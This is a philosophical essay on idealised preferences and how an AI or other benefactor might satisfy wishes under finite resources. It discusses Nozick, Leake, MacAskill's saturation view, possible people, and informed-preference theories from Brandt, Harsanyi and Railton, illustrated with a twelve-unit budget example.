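# Idealised preferences and how to satisfy them when resources are finite

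## Why finite resources force a choice among wishes

Idealised preferences are the preferences a person would have under specified better conditions, such as full information, more time to think or better self-knowledge. Philosophers use the idea to explain what makes a life go well and what it takes to respect another person's will. Writers on artificial intelligence use it for a more practical purpose. If a very powerful AI is to do what people want, someone has to define "want", because people hold false beliefs, change their minds and ask for things they later regret. Any person or government with great power and good intentions faces the same difficulty. Even a benefactor who knew exactly what everyone truly wanted would have to decide how much of it to provide, and to whom, because resources are finite.

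### A rule for unlimited resources

Suppose first that resources are unlimited. The benefactor could then follow a simple rule that every being, life or world that someone would want to exist should exist. The rule has no established name, but "existence criterion" describes it. Formally, *x* gets to exist if at least one person *i* wants *x* to exist. The benefactor can apply this test to each candidate separately, without ranking them, because no candidate has to give way to another. It doesn't matter how strongly *i* wants *x*, how many other people want it, or whether *i* would rather have *y*, since *y* gets to exist as well.

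When resources are unlimited, mistakes about what someone wants are also easy to correct. Suppose someone asks for a castle but would ask for a cottage after a winter there. The benefactor can provide both and let the person move between them, with little need to find out which wish was the real one.

The closest classic parallel is a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You can imagine any world you would like to live in, with any inhabitants, including people who have never lived. Every rational inhabitant can then stay or leave for a world they imagine, whose inhabitants have the same choice. Some worlds may be stable, meaning that no inhabitant can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, draws the corollary that people who disagree about which world is best cannot share a utopia, but each can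 have one with people who agree with them.

Bader also notes two ways the model differs from real communities. In the model, imagining a world takes almost no resources, and the worlds are isolated from each other. Founding or joining a real community takes a lot of resources, so people may stay in one they think second-best because moving would take too many. Real communities also interfere with each other. Nozick's own list of differences begins with the fact that we cannot create all the people whose existence we desire.

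Even in Nozick's model, the company of people who are free to leave stays scarce. Nobody can set up a world in which he is absolute monarch and exploits the rest, because the rest would do better in the same world without him. A group will admit a newcomer only if it gains at least as much from him as it gives up to him. Since he can imagine any number of rival groups, their offers rise until he receives the full value of his contribution. Nozick argued this intuitively, without a formal proof, and conceded that his conditions do not guarantee that any stable world exists. For example, if a community of *n* members produces *n*² units of utility and divides them equally, each member gets *n*, so everyone keeps leaving for a larger community. However easy worlds are to create, people who wish for the company of others who have a say in the matter must therefore offer them something in return.

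The criterion also settles only whether a being exists, not how well it lives. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related point in *For The People Who Are Still Alive*. He suggested that if the universe is large enough for everyone to exist somewhere, the decision to create one more person here matters less, and the main concern should be that those who are born have good lives. He added that he was not sure this made sense.

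### Wishes that more resources cannot reconcile

Unlimited resources would end competition for materials, but some wishes would still contradict each other. Wishes that something exist *somewhere* are compatible if there is enough room, so one person can have a forest planet and another an endless city. But a wish that something exist *nowhere* can conflict with other wishes however much room there is. If one person wants bullfighting to continue and another wants there to be none anywhere, adding more worlds doesn't help, because the second wish applies to those worlds too. Wishes for rank can also conflict regardless of resources, since two violinists cannot each be the best alive.

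Wishes about what happens to other people are the most troubling. One person's wish that a neighbour suffer conflicts with the neighbour's wish not to, and there is no reason to think such wishes are rare or confined to malicious people. A commenter on *Managing risks while trying to do good* observes that the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture has been common in many times and places, and that people genuinely trying to do good have held it.

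Suppose the persecutor would accept any heretic, including one who does not yet exist. Read literally, the existence criterion would then have the benefactor create a heretic to be tortured. Tamsin Leake's essay *existential self-determination*, on how an AI might handle wishes about which beings come to exist, suggests that the AI should probably create only beings who would retroactively consent to existing. This restriction is attractive and would block the creation of such a heretic, but it ranks the created being's wish above its would-be creator's. It also does not protect heretics who already exist. The criterion can avoid ranking wishes only where satisfying them takes no resources and they do not conflict.

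### What scarcity adds

Now suppose the benefactor has a finite total of resources, *R*, and that granting the wishes would take amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on. If these amounts add up to *R* or less, and no wishes conflict, the benefactor can still grant everything. If they add up to more than *R*, the benefactor must decide whom to count, which of their wishes are genuine, and how much each person or wish receives.

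The set of beings whose preferences count is the *extrapolation base*. It might include only people alive today, or also future people, animals and AI systems. Including more beings takes nothing from anyone under the unlimited criterion, but under a fixed budget each additional claimant leaves less for the others. People whom the benefactor creates to satisfy somebody's wish may also become claimants, which gives people a reason to have allies created. Nozick faced a version of this problem in his model, where an imaginer could fill a world with slaves who want nothing more than to live in it. He ruled out describing a world so that its inhabitants' devotion to it follows logically, or follows causally in a way the imaginer knows about.

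Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that autonomy can merit respect even in a being that has no welfare, meaning that its life cannot go better or worse for it. Autonomy here is roughly the capacity for self-government that makes someone the author of their own thoughts and actions. If he is right, a benefactor who considered only beings that can benefit would leave out some whose will matters.

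Knowing everyone's preferences does not settle how much each person should receive. Economists and decision theorists describe preferences with a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If Ana prefers a garden to a workshop and a workshop to nothing, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 describe her ordering, but so do 200, 100 and 0. Comparing her numbers with Ben's therefore doesn't show whose gain is bigger. Dividing resources between them requires either a further rule for comparing people's gains or a rule that avoids the comparison. A commenter on *We ideally want to move reality closer to the efficient frontier*, an online post about personal utopias, proposes a simple rule of the second kind, in which a superintelligent AI could impose equal budgets of computing power without any bargaining.

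### Saying, choosing, wanting and benefiting

Deciding which wishes are genuine requires some definitions. Kalle Grill, in *Respect for what?*, adopts the philosopher Daniel Hausman's definition of a *preference* as an all-things-considered comparative evaluation. To prefer tea to coffee in this sense is to favour it after weighing everything that bears on the choice for you, including taste, health and passing impulse. A wish, in the ordinary sense, is then a preference that something should exist or happen rather than not.

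Grill points out that liberal writers often treat a person's choice, preference and will as the same thing, and that this would be harmless if people knew the relevant facts, had stable and coherent preferences, and acted on them. None of these assumptions is realistic. For example, people's preferences can depend on the order in which they see the options, so a benefactor who asked the same questions in a different order might get a different list of wishes.

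Grill discusses John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge, in which a man's choice differs from his preference. The man chooses to cross without knowing that the bridge is about to give way, and there is no time to warn him. He does not want to fall into the river. Mill held that an officer could seize him without really infringing his liberty. Grill gives the choice more weight, arguing that people are partly their "acting selves" and that even their mistaken choices deserve some respect. He argues that actual preferences also deserve respect, and that the most is due to what he calls true preferences, the informed and coherent subset of the preferences a person already has.

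That last phrase makes Grill's true preferences narrower than idealised preferences. True preferences are ones the person already has, like the man's aversion to drowning, whereas idealised preferences can include ones the person would acquire only after learning a great deal. A benefactor who acts on those is relying on a prediction about the person, and so has more ways to be wrong.

What people say they want can differ from what they do. Someone may insist that she wants to eat less cake while taking another slice. *Value Extrapolation*, a wiki entry by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness on idealised values in machine ethics, uses the similar case of someone who wishes she did not want so much cake to illustrate second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The person taking another slice states her second-order desire but acts on her desire for cake, and it isn't obvious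 that either desire is fake.

Satisfying a person's informed preference may also fail to benefit them. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger, knowing the risks and having thought about it for a year, may be doing exactly what she most wants, even though the operation does some harm to her health and leaves her worse off, at least in the narrow sense of wellbeing. Grill distinguishes respect, which concerns a person's will, from care, which concerns their wellbeing. A benefactor has to know which of the two it is trying to offer, because respect gives it a reason to support the woman's donation, while care gives it a reason not to.

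Other tests are based on where a preference came from instead of what the person knows. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, reserves "authentic" for preferences whose satisfaction makes our lives go well, and proposes that a preference is authentic if and only if it has no covert explanation. A preference based on ignorance could pass this test, since Mill's traveller may know why he wants to cross the bridge and be wrong only about whether it is safe.

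Two more terms describe ways of getting from present preferences to idealised ones. *Extrapolation* means working out, from a person as they are now, what they would want under the better conditions. *Deliberation* is the learning, arguing and reflecting, actual or simulated, through which preferences change. Citizens deliberate when they argue for a month and change their minds. If an AI instead estimates what they would have come to want, perhaps by simulating the month, it is extrapolating.

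### Twelve units and three wishes

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share 12 units of building materials. Ana wants a walled garden, which needs 6 units. Ben wants a sanatorium high in the mountains, which needs 9, because he believes thin air will cure his lungs. Cleo wants an observatory, which needs 5. The three projects need 20 units in total, 8 more than they have.

Ben's belief is false. A clinic in the valley would cure him using 4 units, and he would choose it if he knew the facts. Replacing his stated wish with the corrected one lowers the total to 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 units, which still leaves a shortage of 3 units, down from 8.

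Besides saving materials, the correction lets the benefactor grant any two of the three wishes. Before it, only Ana's and Cleo's fitted within the budget together, at 11 units, so Ben was the obvious person to disappoint. However, the benefactor can no longer guard against misjudging Ben by building both of his projects, as it could have done with the castle and the cottage. The sanatorium and the clinic together would take 13 units, more than the whole budget, so Ben bears the loss if the benefactor has misjudged him.

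Information can also increase the resources needed to satisfy wishes. If a 14-unit hospital had been the only thing that could cure him, the informed total would have been 25, and idealising would have made the shortage worse.

Once the wishes are corrected, somebody still has to divide the 12 units. Equal shares of 4 cover Ben's clinic exactly but leave Ana 2 units short and Cleo 1 unit short. Four-fifths of an observatory may be worth nothing to Cleo, so it might be better to complete two projects and disappoint one person entirely, but that requires a reason for choosing that person. This also assumes only three people have a claim. If a fourth person whose wish needs 3 units also counts, the total rises to 18 and equal shares fall to 3, which is too little for Ben's clinic.

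Some of the main views start from which beings should exist, and others from what a fully informed person would want. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI do what people's extrapolated wishes agree on. Other writers define what people want by the outcome of deliberation, or stay close to the preferences people already have. Other proposals are rules for dividing resources, some of them drawn from bargaining theory.

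## Views that begin with which beings should exist

Philosophers stated rules like the existence criterion long before anyone discussed AI. One is the Principle of Plenitude, which Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, credits to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, among others. It holds that a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who has unlimited resources, would create a wide variety of worthwhile lives instead of only the best kind. Under the principle, a kind of life belongs in creation because it is worth living, whether or not anyone wished for it.

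William James came closer in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891). He argued that any creature's demand, however slight, ought to be satisfied for its own sake unless it conflicts with another creature's demand. The existence criterion follows as a special case, because a demand that something should exist is one kind of demand. James also saw that the actual world cannot satisfy all demands together, and proposed satisfying as many as possible. Counting demands favours those that take few resources to satisfy. The 6 units of materials for Ana's walled garden might instead provide garden benches for six other people, and their six demands would outweigh her one, however much she wanted the garden.

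### Existential self-determination

A recent idea related to the criterion comes from Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on the theory of AI agents. In her essay on existential self-determination, she rejects the idea that a person is one continuous thing, so her basic unit is the "moral-patient-instant", a being whose interests matter, taken at a single moment. For example, you at noon and you a second later are two moral-patient-instants.

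Each instant has wishes about which instants should come next. Leake wants something like a future version of herself to exist, and may want other beings to exist too. She also wants everyone else to have their wishes about the future just as much as she has hers. An AI weighs these wishes against constraints such as the computing power required and the need to resolve conflicts, according to whatever higher-level values its makers gave it. It then creates the next instants, which have their own wishes about what follows them. Ordinary survival is the special case in which each instant wants a successor much like itself. Someone who would rather change a great deal, or become two people, wants different successors.

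The wishes also cover what each future mind experiences and which other minds it meets. Leake therefore suspects that any meaningful value could be expressed as an answer to which instants should come next. If she is right, a utility function would assign numbers to sets of instants. On this view, wishes about things nobody experiences don't count. In her example, you can want everyone to see a green Moon, but you can't want the Moon itself to be painted green.

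This exclusion could save a lot of scarce resources, because changing what people see takes fewer of them than painting the Moon. But it discards wishes that many people have and would keep on reflection, such as the wish that a glacier survive after its last visitor has left. On a strict reading, the AI could also give Cleo a convincing display of the stars instead of her observatory, provided she never found out.

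Leake admits that it is unclear how to determine what an instant wants its successors to be. This gap is serious because an instant is too brief to deliberate in. Its considered wishes can only be what it would want if it went on thinking, which she discusses in a separate proposal.

Leake doesn't say how to weigh the wishes against the resources they would take either. In a comment about how much different species matter, she suggests imagining that the universe has enough resources left for one more hour of good experience before it runs down, all of it for one species, and asking how much you would value each option. That is a sensible way to examine your own priorities, but it is less useful to an AI that has to decide whose priorities to use.

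### Consent and children

Leake's condition that new beings should retroactively consent to existing also applies to your self tomorrow, which she counts as a new being. The AI therefore has to judge whether that self would consent, and Leake hopes hers would.

But a person's selves at different instants can disagree. In the comments on *everything is okay*, her short story about a utopia, Leake mentions a friend who took LSD and had a very bad time for the rest of the day. The friend is now glad to have tried it, but Leake thinks the friend would have strongly disagreed that day. If the self at every instant must consent, the AI should have prevented the experience. If the later self's approval is enough, the condition permits suffering that the sufferer rejects, for the benefit of someone who is a different being on Leake's own account of identity.

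Leake's practical answer is to let people try things and restore them from a backup if they seem to be suffering too much, or end their existence if that is closest to what they would want. A reader proposed letting trusted friends decide when to reverse a change, with the person's old self having the final say. Leake objected that even your past self is a third party. On her premises that seems right, but it also means that nobody can consent in advance for a later self, so "retroactive consent" is always the AI's prediction about a being who does not exist yet.

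The problem is more acute with children. In the comments on *everything is okay*, Leake said her utopia would allow no children, only copies of existing people, because she found children too hard to figure out. A reader asked whether many people would then really want families and be unable to have them. She agreed that they would, if no alternative could satisfy them. She suggested that parents could create a merged version of their minds, which would state its preferences in advance and then agree to modify itself until it was reasonably childlike. Alternatively, a fake mind with no moral status could occupy the child's body until a certain age, when the merged mind would replace it. She acknowledged that a more capable AI might find a way to make real children viable.

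The merged mind has an advantage over an ordinary child because somebody exists beforehand who can agree. But many would-be parents want someone new, and a modified copy of themselves would be a poor substitute. A child may need no more resources than a copy, and no existing person need object. The rule refuses these parents out of concern for a being who doesn't exist and would probably be glad to exist. It was meant to give everyone a say in who comes to exist, yet it denies one of the most common wishes of that kind.

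### The saturation view

MacAskill starts from the value of lives rather than from anyone's preferences. He worries about what he calls the monoculture problem. If digital minds become possible, a civilisation could search for the life that yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it as many times as physics allows. Most standard theories of population ethics imply that it should.

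MacAskill imagines a world of varied and excellent lives, then imagines raising everyone's wellbeing to the level of the best-off person. This improves the world, because some people gain and nobody loses. He then imagines replacing everyone with an exact copy of that best-off person. The wellbeing levels don't change, so on any theory that ranks worlds only by those levels, the two worlds are equally good. Such a theory therefore implies that the world of copies is better than the original varied world, which MacAskill finds very hard to believe.

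The forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* had earlier asked whether doubling the number of identical copies of yourself doubles the value of the pleasure you experience. MacAskill answers that similar experiences add less and less value. He imagines all possible types of experience as a landscape, with similar types close together. Each experience that exists adds "intensity" to its own point and to points nearby, in proportion to its wellbeing. A saturation function, φ, converts intensity into value, rising ever more slowly towards a ceiling it never reaches. The value of a world is the total of φ(positive intensity) over the landscape minus the total of φ(negative intensity).

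He illustrates this with a three-by-three grid of types and φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). The central type contains only barely good or barely bad experiences, which affect only their own cell. Experiences of the other eight types spread their intensity equally over their own cell and all the cells that touch it. An experience in the middle of the top row therefore affects six cells. If a world has 6 units of wellbeing there and none elsewhere, each of the six cells receives an intensity of 1. Since φ(1) = ½, the world is worth 6 × ½ = 3.

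Suppose we add 6 more units of wellbeing. If they go to the same type, the six cells rise to an intensity of 2, and since φ(2) = ⅔, the world is worth 6 × ⅔ = 4. If they go to the middle of the bottom row instead, this puts the top and bottom rows at 1 and the middle row at 2, so the world is worth 6 × ½ + 3 × ⅔ = 5. The same wellbeing adds twice as much value when it goes to a different type (2 instead of 1). Copies of the top-row experience alone can never bring the total to 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

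Unlike the existence criterion, this is a rule for spending a limited budget, but it can rank people's claims oddly. If a vast number of people want to live in much the same fishing village and one person wants to be a hermit in a cave, it may favour the hermit simply because hermits are rare. To limit this effect, MacAskill suggests that returns should diminish noticeably only after an astronomical number of near-copies, so at any ordinary scale each villager counts almost in full. He also prefers to count experiences instead of whole lives. Otherwise the view would favour people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

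One reader of Forethought's newsletter doubted that variety matters in itself, pointing out that moving from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better, and asking what you could say to the people who lose. I think this objection succeeds if a benefactor aims to satisfy wishes, because variety doesn't satisfy any wishes unless someone wants it.

 If people do want a varied world, their wishes already give the benefactor a reason to provide one.

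Another reader asked why value should have a ceiling. A logarithm also gives diminishing returns, and so also favours variety, but it has no upper limit. Without the ceiling, a large enough population of barely happy people would again be better than a smaller population with excellent lives, a result that MacAskill designed the view to avoid. The intuition that copies add less value doesn't justify a ceiling by itself, so he has to defend the ceiling partly by its consequences. Even with the ceiling, the view still allows one version of that result. People whose great joys and great miseries almost cancel out can have every kind of good experience, so enough of them could outrank a smaller population with excellent lives. MacAskill accepts this because he doesn't find it repugnant.

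Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the landscape itself, arguing that no theorist can draw it beforehand because people find out which lives are worth living by trying them. It describes variety as a by-product of free people developing in their own ways. MacAskill concedes that, for now, the landscape is a mathematical structure chosen to give the results he wants. This makes the view hard to apply, although copies might still add less value even if nobody could measure similarity.

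### Suffering and infinite worlds

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view comes from worlds with a great deal of suffering. If each further unit of suffering is as bad as the one before, there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, but there is still a limit to how good one can be. Tiny risks of extreme suffering then dominate every decision. The view would imply that we should accept a guaranteed, enormous amount of suffering to avoid a near-certain utopia with a minuscule chance of a sufficiently larger amount.

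Suppose instead that suffering saturates as happiness does. If enough similar suffering already exists, adding more makes almost no difference, so adding a vast amount along with one barely good life can improve the world. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem. He replies that any view with a lower limit on value has a similar problem once it maximises expected value. For example, suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. On such a view, it can be worth taking a deal that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. He would set the limit astronomically low, so that such cases arise only at scales where intuitions may be unreliable.

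His reply shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't make the verdict easier to accept. A benefactor who considered the victims' wishes would avoid that verdict, because the trillionth victim wants the suffering to stop as much as the first did.

Infinite worlds are a problem for theories that add up wellbeing, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total doesn't change the total. On the saturation view, every world has a finite value that some improvements can still raise. For example, if a world contains infinitely many copies of one happy life, adding a few very different happy lives makes it better. But a reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that an infinite world may already contain infinitely many experiences of every type, in which case nothing anyone does, including murder, matters.

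MacAskill raised this himself and thinks our world may well be like that. He leans towards measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities. One more good experience then always adds at least an infinitesimal amount, which gives the right ranking of murder and rescue in a fully saturated world. But this works only as a tie-breaker. If any part of the landscape is unsaturated, any finite gain there, however small, would outweigh every rescue in the saturated parts.

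### Whether merely possible beings have a claim

Which beings the existence criterion favours creating depends heavily on who can be the "someone" in it. If only existing people count, Ana can ask for a child, but the child has no claim of its own. If merely possible people count too, everyone who would want to exist supports their own creation, and there is no obvious limit to how many such people there are.

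Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives a simple case for leaving out people who will never exist. You can press a button that creates Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, without making anyone else better or worse off. If you don't press it, there is no objection to your choice from Eve's point of view, because she will never exist. The forum essay *Conditional interests, asymmetries and EA priorities* bases the same conclusion on interests. We have a reason to satisfy an interest that exists, but no reason to create one just to satisfy it.

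The first objection to this view is that it leaves out the value of future generations. Derek Parfit, in an essay on person-affecting principles, imagines that people discover how to live for a thousand years in a way that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, this one is no worse than a future with many more happy generations. A benefactor who served only existing people could object to it only if those people happened to want humanity to continue.

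Counting only people alive today also leaves out future generations. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a strict version of this view gives us no moral reason to reduce the effects of climate change on those generations, and may give us a reason not to if doing so is costly. Parfit (1976), in *Rights, interests, and possible people*, distinguished future people, who will exist whatever we do, from possible people, who will exist only if we make a particular choice. Counting future people as well only partly solves the problem, because large policies change who meets whom and so who is born. A careless policy does not make someone worse off if they would never have existed without it and their life is worth living.

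Roberts, in *Modal Ethics* (2018), takes a middle position. She argues that merely possible people have moral status, meaning that if we create them, we may not leave them worse off when we could make them better off without unduly burdening others. On her view, this status doesn't require us to create them or imply that their existence would improve the world. This fits both cases well, since Eve has no complaint if nobody creates her but a strong one if somebody creates her and then neglects her. If creating a child takes 1 unit and giving it a decent life takes 5, the benefactor should therefore budget 6 units for the parents' wish.

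### Beings who are easy to please

A benefactor that gets credit for every satisfied preference can raise its total by creating beings whose preferences are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom note that designers could give digital minds very easy preferences, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. Such minds might also need far fewer resources than people do. If each needs a thousandth of a unit, the 6 units for Ana's garden would be enough for 6,000 of them, all fully satisfied as soon as they exist.

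Some philosophers exclude such preferences when they are unreasonable, like an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others count a preference only if the person endorses it, or if it comes with signs of real feeling such as joy or stress. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could probably meet these requirements too, by building minds that want love, knowledge and achievement, endorse wanting them, and get them in virtual reality using few resources. It is then unclear whether anything is wrong with the preferences, and the remaining complaint is that these minds would take resources that existing people want.

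Leake's consent condition doesn't help here, because designers can produce consent too. Shulman and Bostrom discuss engineering minds to support the rights of existing humans, and see two differences from doing the same to a child. The programmer may have no natural default preferences to leave in place, and so must choose some. The resulting mind also need not have suppressed desires that conflict with the chosen ones. These differences may make the engineering permissible, but we still couldn't learn from the mind's consent whether its life was good, because a mind built to approve of its existence would approve either way.

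niplav (2023) takes the thought further. If the preferences of possible people count, we should create beings who want to exist as intensely as possible. They might not enjoy their lives, because wanting to exist and being happy are different things. The being with the strongest such preference might not look remotely human, and niplav suggests something like an intricate web of diamond the size of a bacterium. Counting only existing preferences might not prevent such an outcome, because one of them could be a preference that as many copies as possible of that same preference should exist.

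The problem also arises within a single life. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) examines four principles for adding up a person's satisfied desires. He finds one implausible for several reasons. The other three treat creating and then satisfying a new desire as good for the person. Under these three, anyone could improve their life by acquiring many desires that the world already satisfies.

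Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, defends antifrustrationism, the view that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all. Creating preferences in order to satisfy them therefore does no good. If we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red, we have done her no favour. Creating 6,000 easily pleased minds achieves nothing either, so Ana keeps her garden. But the view also implies that a life in which every wish comes true is no better than never having lived, and that a life with a single frustrated wish is worse. With finite resources almost everyone has some frustrated wishes, so the view counts against creating almost anyone.

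A less drastic answer is to give priority to preferences that don't depend on the benefactor's choice. St. Jules, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him abandon them all and care only about reading science, but over his lifetime he would be happier and have more of his desires satisfied. St. Jules argues that if the man would rather not take the pill, taking it could be worse for him, because it would replace his present attachments with desires that exist only because of the pill. St. Jules considers a compromise in which a large enough gain could still justify the change, but rejects it as imposing on people instead of listening to them.

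This protects Ana from the 6,000 minds and the man from the pill, but only until someone creates the new preferences. Once the minds exist, their wishes seem to matter as much as anyone's, and people again have an incentive to have allies created. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits that we would accept for humans who could reproduce as fast as software. Would-be parents might have to post a bond that covers their offspring's needs, or get a permit under a quota. People who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A benefactor could likewise require anyone who wants a new being to provide for it from their own share of resources.

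## Idealised preferences as what a fully informed person would want

Ben would give up his sanatorium if he knew the facts about mountain air. Many philosophers have built general theories on corrections of this kind, holding roughly that what is good for you is what you would want if you knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces the idea at least as far back as Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered equating a man's future good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him.

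Information can add wants as well as remove them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Sobel also imagines having no desire for pineapple, although he would love it if he tasted it. A benefactor who relied on stated wishes would pay for the wedding but would not know to offer the pineapple.

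### Brandt, Harsanyi and Lewis on the ideal conditions

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a psychological test for whether a desire is rational. You repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as you can, including what would probably follow from satisfying the desire and from leaving it unsatisfied. Nobody tells you what you ought to want during this process, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him in childhood might find that his aversion fades once he dwells on how rarely dogs bite. If it doesn't fade, it is rational in Brandt's sense, even if other people find it odd.

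The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1982), distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Your manifest preferences are those your behaviour reveals, including any that come from factual errors, careless reasoning or strong passing emotion. Your true preferences are the ones you would have if you knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi defended this definition by appealing to preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. On this principle, saying that someone wants something bad for him can only mean that what he is pursuing conflicts with his own preferences at some deeper level.

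Brandt's and Harsanyi's definitions can disagree about addiction. An addict's craving may survive any amount of vivid reflection, so Brandt's test would count it as rational even if the addict has concluded that he would be much better off without the drug. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi found this unacceptable because he thought the addict should rely on his own considered judgement rather than on a psychological procedure outside his rational control. The addict's considered preference may be to quit, even on days when he gives in. By the same standard, a dying patient who thinks it over and decides to continue with addictive painkillers has an informed preference for them.

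In that paper, Harsanyi renamed true preferences "informed preferences", because the definition is about information. But he also required the preferences to be genuine, which information alone cannot ensure. He excluded compulsions, such as a neurotic's need to wash his hands all day, and tastes that people have talked themselves into because they are fashionable. A compulsion can be hard to tell from an unusual taste, and Harsanyi suggested that the more pointless the behaviour looks, the more likely it is to be a compulsion. This test relies on an observer's sense of what is worth doing, which preference autonomy was supposed to exclude.

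Harsanyi conceded that nobody has direct access to "correct information", so anyone who works out another person's informed preferences has to use the best information they have. Ben believes he already has the facts, so he thinks his informed preference is for the sanatorium. A benefactor who claims to know what Ben truly wants is therefore only as reliable as its medical knowledge. Harsanyi offered two ways to estimate informed preferences. The benefactor can reason from Ben's own preferences, since a patient who wants to recover will usually prefer the medicine that works. It can also look at what people with experience of an option prefer, and assume Ben would agree unless something about him makes the option unsuitable. The second method will tend to misjudge people with unusual tastes.

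Harsanyi did not think that knowing someone's informed preferences gives others a right to enforce them. He allowed coercion only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. He thought he had no right to forcibly stop an alcoholic from drinking, but also no obligation to buy him another drink. On this view, a benefactor could decline to spend 9 units on the sanatorium, but if Ben had 9 units of his own, the benefactor should let him build it.

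In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, meaning that you imagine the thing accurately and completely. As Sobel points out, this doesn't require knowing every fact. If you are deciding whether to move to a mountain village, you need an accurate sense of what a winter evening there is like, but you don't need to know the history of its parish council.

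### Why the informed self has to give advice

All these definitions face a difficulty when ignorance is part of the person's situation. Suppose Ana wants to see a film tonight and doesn't know when it starts. It would be good for her to look up the times, but a fully informed Ana wouldn't want to, because she already knows them. If Ana's good is whatever her informed self would want to do, looking up the times does nothing for her. A benefactor who applied this definition would also see no value in schools or libraries, since no fully informed person wants to learn anything. Muehlhauser and Williamson use the film example to explain why several philosophers switched from asking what the informed self would want to asking what it would advise.

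Peter Railton's definition, in "Facts and Values" (1986), avoids the mistake. A person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without errors of reasoning. On this definition, the informed Ana would want the Ana who doesn't know the times to look them up.

Harsanyi handled a similar case without an adviser. James Griffin described someone who dislikes caviar now but would love it after training his palate, and concluded that informed preferences give the wrong answer about whether to serve it to him. Harsanyi replied that the person's informed preference is to eat caviar with a trained palate, and that he has no liking for it with an untrained one. Describing the options in enough detail solves this problem, and could help with the film times if one option is "looking them up while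 not knowing them". Railton's wording includes the person's actual circumstances in the question from the start.

The adviser's position also limits what it can recommend. Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the adviser, your informed self, cannot want you to want something that it would be irrational for you to want. You must have a rational way to acquire the desire, so what the adviser can reasonably want for you depends on what it could reliably convey to you. Suppose it knows that the stranger opposite you on the train would become your closest friend. If it can't credibly tell you this, it can't reasonably want you to strongly desire his company, although it might want you to be in a talkative mood.

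### Antisocial preferences

Harsanyi's definition of a true preference doesn't rule out cruelty. Suppose Dora envies Ben and wants him to stay ill. She knows the facts, reasons carefully and is calm, so her wish counts as a true preference.

Harsanyi accepted that antisocial preferences, in particular those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, may be among a person's true preferences, but he excluded them from social utility, the total that a utilitarian society tries to maximise. He argued that utilitarian obligations to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards Dora cannot oblige anyone to help her hurt Ben out of malice. Dora remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of her personality has no claim to be considered.

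This exclusion is a moral filter that Harsanyi added after idealising. It would be unnecessary if full information always removed malice. Sometimes full information might do so. A persecutor who tortures heretics to save their souls would have no reason to continue if he learned that torture saves nobody. But Dora's envy need not depend on a factual mistake, and a sadist enjoys vivid knowledge of the victim's suffering.

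The filter is consistent with preference autonomy, which is a principle about what is good for Dora. Harsanyi can say that her wish is genuine and still deny that anyone has a reason to grant it. But the filter does mean that a benefactor needs moral judgement as well as knowledge of what people want. Harsanyi admired the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, but noted that Nelson gave no clear criterion for telling them apart.

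By 1992 Harsanyi had drawn a clearer line by excluding all "external" preferences from social utility. These are, roughly, preferences about other people's lives instead of one's own. The rule removes Dora's envy without anyone having to judge her motives, but it also removes a stranger's hope that Ben recovers and an animal lover's wish that there be no bullfighting anywhere. A wish that some other being should exist is usually external too, so a benefactor who started from the existence criterion and applied this rule would discard many of the wishes that the criterion was meant to satisfy.

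### Whether one mind can compare many lives

An adviser who compares whole lives needs to know what each would be like to live. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable. He claimed that some lives can be evaluated only from experience, and that experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another as the person living it would. In his example, your adviser might need to compare all the first kisses you could have, but could experience only one of them as a first kiss.

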